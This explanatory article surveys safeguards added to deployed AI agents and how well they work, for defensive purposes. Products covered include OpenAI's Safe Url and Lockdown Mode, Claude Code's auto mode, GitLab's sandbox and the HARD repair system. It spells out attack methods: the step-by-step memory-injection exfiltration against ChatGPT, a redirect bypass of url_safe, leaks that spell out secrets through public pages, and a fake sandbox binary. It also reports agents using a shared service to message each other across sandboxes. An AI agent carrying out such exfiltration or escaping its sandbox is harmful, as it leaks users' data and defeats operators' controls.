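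The remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over directly to agents, because it relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a database tell a command from a value. Natural language has no grammar that marks this difference. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models separate instructions from data.

Content security policies are a closer model, since they restrict new code without anyone having to judge whether it is harmless. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why they can't be applied to agents directly. A script's source is usually clear from the address given in the page, whereas the source of an instruction in a model's context is hard to establish. A website's owner also decides in advance which scripts the page needs, while an agent's user often gives a loose request and expects the agent to find further instructions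 along the way.

### What fits onto an existing agent

A June 2026 comparison by Narisetty and colleagues classifies seven designs by whether they can be attached to an unmodified agent. One of them, FORGE, checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language. Another, RTBAS, labels data and holds back tool calls whose labels break a rule, partly with a language model's help. The same classification applies to egress proxies, sandboxes and model updates.

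| Safeguard | Retrofit? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | Yes | The network settings around the agent |
| Sandbox | Usually | How the agent or its commands start, with exceptions for tools that break |
| Model update | Yes, but only by the model's developer | The model's weights |
| Progent, FORGE | Yes | Tool calls pass through a checker, and someone supplies the rules |
| RTBAS | Partly | Tool calls pass through a checker that includes a model |
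| Conseca | No | The agent's planning and execution have to be separate |
| Dual model | No | The program that coordinates the models |
| CaMeL | No | The whole agent, which now runs inside an interpreter |
| FIDES | No | The planner |

An egress proxy, which filters outbound traffic, needs the least cooperation from the agent. Docker documents a single command that blocks a sandbox's traffic except to listed hosts, such as a package library and GitHub. The operator still has to find out which hosts the agent itself needs, and an attacker with an account on one of the listed hosts could use it to receive stolen data.

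Model updates are the easiest retrofit for users, who get a new version and keep their tools. OpenAI patches its Atlas browser agent this way after automated attackers find a weakness. But a company that builds on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it and has to wait for the developer to update it.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that retrofitting is already solved, at least in prototype. They are right that a monitor can be attached after release, but their classification relies on what each system's designers claim, and it doesn't measure the overhead the monitor adds, such as the many extra model calls that Progent needed in their own test.

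A monitor also needs actions in a form it can check. In O'Reilly's example, a procurement agent tries to approve an invoice for $1.2 million. If the proposal arrives as a tool call with a vendor and an amount, ordinary code can compare the amount with a $50,000 limit and discard the call. If the agent writes "please approve the Acme invoice" in prose, another language model has to interpret it, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. An agent with narrow tools is therefore much easier to retrofit with safeguards than one that types shell commands or clicks on a screen.

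The designs that require a rebuild record where each value came from, which no attached monitor yet does. Progent's proxy can detect that the studio's assistant is trying to pay £1,840 to a certain account, but not that a stranger supplied the account number, because the model has already mixed together everything it read. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether anyone can add such tracking without access to the model's internal workings. The supplier list makes up for this with account numbers, since a number is either on it or not. No comparable list exists for the wording of an email, which might contain somebody's salary.

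### ChatGPT from the memory leak to Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's replies can include images that the app loads from the web, so planted text can leak private data by making the model put that data in an image's address. OpenAI added a check against this in late 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the check, called url_safe, told the app whether a link or image was safe to display.

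In February 2024, OpenAI introduced memory, which lets ChatGPT keep information from one chat for use in later ones. By that September it had extended the feature to free and paid accounts, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) recounts. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then demonstrated an attack on the macOS app that turned a single injection into lasting surveillance:

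1. ChatGPT reads a hostile web page or document for the user.
2. Text in it makes ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory.
3. In each later chat, the instruction makes ChatGPT add an invisible image to its reply, with the user's data in the image's address.
4. The app loads the image, and the attacker's server receives the data.

OpenAI released a fixed version of the app that month. Vulcan Cyber says the fix used url_safe to stop the data from leaving, and quotes Rehberger's warning that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store memories chosen by an attacker. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* therefore calls it a partial fix. Users who had already opened the hostile page still had to find and delete the planted instruction. Tenable also got past the url_safe check with bing.com links that redirected elsewhere, because the check accepted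 whole domains.

Safe Url, which OpenAI described in January 2026, is a more general remedy. It targets any leak through a web address, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains the principle that an agent should open an address automatically only if it is already publicly indexed. If an address was public before the conversation began, the model can't have composed it from the user's secrets. If any other address would pass on information from the conversation, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. The check covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

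Some useful links fail this check. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link telling a car-search site that the user lives in London. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

Safe Url also allows a narrower leak. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for OpenAI to index them, and have the agent open these public pages in an order that spells out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests that OpenAI could limit such leaks by storing pages for a few minutes or by refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of a new feature. This is plausible, because OpenAI already had url_safe when the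 macOS leak happened.

Lockdown Mode, from February 2026, removes exits instead of checking them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode turns off or limits the following features:

- live web access, leaving only stored copies of pages, so that browsing sends no request outside OpenAI's controlled network;
- images in responses, and file downloads;
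- Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites;
- network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code;
- live connections to other services.

The mode is optional. OpenAI first offered it on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where an administrator has to enable it. On 4 June, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that companies set up themselves. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and aims it at people such as executives and security teams.

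Lockdown Mode is a structural fix, but it removes many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. Administrators can keep selected apps, and selected actions within them, available, which makes the mode more useful but also restores some risk. A stored copy of a page can still contain hostile text, so an attacker could still distort an answer. OpenAI doesn't list memory among the features it restricts, so a planted memory might remain after Lockdown Mode is turned on, although an attacker would have far fewer ways to use it to send data out.

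### Claude Code's safeguards and their defaults

Anthropic's engineers advise developers to limit an agent's environment before working on the model's behaviour. Claude Code added its safeguards in a different order, starting with permission prompts, then a sandbox in October 2025, and later auto mode. Auto mode is now the standard protection, while the sandbox remains optional.

According to Anthropic, new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user or an administrator has set another default. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through its API or cloud providers such as Amazon and Google still had to switch it on, so that administrators could review the change first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

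Anthropic also stopped charging customers on the August plans for the extra text the reviewing model processes. This matters when a safeguard is added after release, because customers have a reason to turn it off if it adds to their bill.

The likely reason for the order is compatibility. A sandbox breaks some tools until the user adjusts it, whereas a reviewing model doesn't block any tool in advance. Anthropic's customer examples are consistent with this. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. A mild safeguard that people keep on may well protect them better than a strict one they switch off. Even so, a Claude Code user who never opens the settings now gets a check that sometimes misses dangerous commands, without a sandbox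 to limit what those commands could reach.

### GitLab's sandbox and the missing failure

GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, lets customers run agents on remote machines that carry out automated jobs. It added a sandbox around those agents using Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. GitLab made the sandbox generally available in version 18.8 and added configurable network rules in version 18.10.

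By default, a sandboxed agent can connect only to GitLab itself, GitLab's agent service and its own host machine. Project maintainers can allow more domains in a settings file, and GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* notes that the usual code reviews protect that file. An administrator can also turn on a strict mode that lets projects block more domains but not allow more.

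None of these rules apply if the sandbox fails to start. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* says this can happen when a customer's packaged set of files lacks the sandbox software, or when the machine doesn't give that software the privileges it needs. The agent then runs anyway and can reach any destination its machine can reach. The only sign of the failure is a warning in the job's log.

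GitLab has since added a setting that makes the job fail instead. The owner of a customer's top-level group, or an administrator, has to turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off. GitLab acknowledges a gap in the setting. The job checks for a command named `srt`, but a project that supplies its own files or set-up script controls what that command does. A hostile project could presumably supply an `srt` program that isolates nothing. GitLab also advises customers to restrict the machine's outgoing traffic with a firewall, which a project's files can't replace.

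GitLab had a practical reason to let agents run without protection. Its incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) describes how a change to the default configuration stopped agents from starting when the sandbox was on, because the new configuration used a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. Customers with their own set-ups could still run agents, but new projects with the standard set-up could not until GitLab released a fix. Letting an agent run unprotected avoids such stoppages, but its owner may believe that the network rules still apply.

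Another setting adds a long list of code hosts, package libraries and cloud storage sites to the permitted domains. GitLab leaves it off by default and warns that an agent could use those sites to send data out. InfoQ (2026) likewise points out that attackers can try to exploit any service a sandbox permits. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was a severe case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package service to exchange messages and had it make other internet requests for them.

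Network rules also don't control what an agent does inside GitLab. GitLab has described a beta feature that lets owners allow a tool, block it or require approval for each use. Without it, an agent approved for a project can use any of its tools, including those that delete things.

### Repairing a safeguard that has failed

Safeguards need repairs too, and repairs can make them worse. Anthropic tested this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, in a two-week pilot on auto mode.

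Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

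The result on the unseen set is more informative, because Anthropic could not have tailored the repair to those attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If $m$ is the old miss rate, the new one is

$$m' = \tfrac{1}{2}m + 0.02\,(1 - m).$$

For $m = 12\%$ this gives 7.8%, a clear improvement. The same repair would make the classifier worse if $m$ were below about 3.8%, because the new misses would outnumber the new catches. So as a classifier improves, its developers have to check each repair more carefully for attacks that have begun to work again. Anthropic doesn't report how many more harmless actions the new version blocks, or whether Apollo adapted its attacks to the repaired classifier.

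Fixed rules don't have this problem if developers only tighten them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier prohibition in force, provided that the rules keep their meaning and the software enforces them correctly. However, tightening the rules makes the system less useful, for example when the studio's printer changes banks.

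Repairs also take people's time. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, try to automate them with a system called HARD, which they published in August. HARD leaves the model alone and edits two parts of the software around it, a written security policy that the model reads and a set of rules that can stop its actions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system runs the agent on tasks that contain attacks and records what happens.
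2. It collects the failures, in which the agent did something unsafe or didn't finish the user's task.
3. A language model decides whether the policy or the rules should have prevented each failure.
4. The model rewrites the part responsible, changing as little as possible.

In the paper's notation, let $\mathcal{T}_t$ be the set of recorded runs in round $t$. For a run $\tau$, let $J_{\text{safe}}(\tau)$ and $J_{\text{util}}(\tau)$ be scores from 0 to 1 for safety and usefulness, with minimum acceptable values $\delta_s$ and $\delta_u$. The failures are

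$$\mathcal{F}_t = \{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_t : J_{\text{safe}}(\tau) < \delta_s \ \text{ or } \ J_{\text{util}}(\tau) < \delta_u\}.$$

The second condition matters because a defence that blocked everything would otherwise look perfect.

HARD outperformed three hand-written defences on attacks that were kept out of the repair process. Instructions planted in the agent's memory succeeded in 63.9% of cases with no defence and 36.5% with the best of the three. With HARD, the rate was 13.9% in the paper's results table but 6.7% in its text. For instructions in content the agent read while working, the rate fell from 20.5% to either 1.3% or 1.0%. The table and text also disagree on other attacks, so the exact figures are unreliable, although HARD performs best in both.

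The gains were smaller against attackers who adapted. In one such test, HARD reduced the attack success rate only from 36.1% to 26.5%. In another, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking steps, the rate fell from 30.9% to 12.1%. Both tests used attacks typed in by the user, so they don't show how well HARD would work against someone who kept rewriting a planted email.

Ruan and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on which model made the repairs. When GPT-5.5 made them, 20.3% of memory attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But when a task involved an attack, the agent completed the user's own request only 7.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% before the repair. A company that tested the repaired agent only on clean tasks would have missed this drop. If a company ran HARD on records of real attacks, it would presumably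 also have to protect the repairing model, because those records contain the attackers' text.

### How to judge an added safeguard

These cases suggest five tests for a safeguard added after release. It should block a whole class of attacks, be on by default, and fail safely. Its users should also know which functions it removes and which dangers remain.

| Safeguard | What it closes | On by default? | When it can't do its job | What it removes | What it leaves |
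|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | Most leaks through newly composed web addresses | Built into the features it covers | Asks the user or blocks | Some automatic browsing | Signals sent through public addresses |
| Lockdown Mode | Leaks through live connections | No | OpenAI disables features it can't secure | Much of ChatGPT's work as an agent | Misleading text, and any apps an administrator allows |
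| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands' access beyond set limits | No | The agent may ask to run the command outside | Some tools, until the user adjusts it | Leaks to approved sites, and files that other programs run |
| Auto mode | No whole class, but it stops many harmful actions | On most plans | Returns to permission prompts after repeated blocks | A few harmless actions | Whatever the classifier misses |
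| GitLab's sandbox | Connections to unlisted sites | Yes, in the standard set-up | Runs the agent unprotected, unless the owner forbids it | Access to unlisted sites | Leaks to approved sites |

No safeguard here passes all five tests. Lockdown Mode has the firmest limits but also the biggest downside for users, which is probably why OpenAI doesn't make it the default. Anthropic's fix for Cowork would also pass only some of the tests. It is always on and has no downside for users, but it closes only one approved destination.

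Adding a safeguard later also doesn't undo attacks that have already succeeded. If the studio adds a rule on outgoing mail the day after the assistant forwards the payroll email, the attacker still has the salaries. The owner can change a stolen password but can't make the salaries secret again. Text planted by an attacker may also remain in the agent's memory, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information there long after the original source is gone. Anyone who adds a safeguard after a suspected attack should also inspect the agent's memory, the files it has written and the settings it could change.

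### Who can add it

Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups, each with control over different layers.

- **Developers** train the model to resist injection and work on defences against poisoned memory.
- **Deployers**, who offer an agent to users, can add sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and logs.
- **Providers of tools and harnesses** (the software that runs the agent loop) can build checks into what they supply.
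- **Outside services** that agents deal with, such as shops, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- **Users** decide what an agent may reach, and can withdraw permissions.

This division assigns most of the firm limits to deployers, which favors the association's members, who are developers. But for products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, the developer is also the deployer. Only OpenAI could have built Safe Url, because it depends on OpenAI's index of the web and has to run inside OpenAI's products. GitLab's customers can require the sandbox, but they had to wait for GitLab to offer the setting.

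The studio's owner, as a user, has few of these options. The owner can disconnect the tools for sending mail and opening links, and can ask the bank to confirm any payment to a new account. Only whoever runs the assistant can add the supplier list and the cap.

O'Reilly recommends an order for adding safeguards that doesn't require a new architecture. A company first lists every action its agent can take and ranks them by the worst harm each could cause. It then puts a fixed check in front of the most damaging ones, requiring a person's approval above a set threshold, and only afterwards goes back to filtering what the agent reads. The studio would therefore add checks to its assistant's payments first and its outgoing mail second. Tracing which email each figure came from would have to wait until someone rebuilt the planner.
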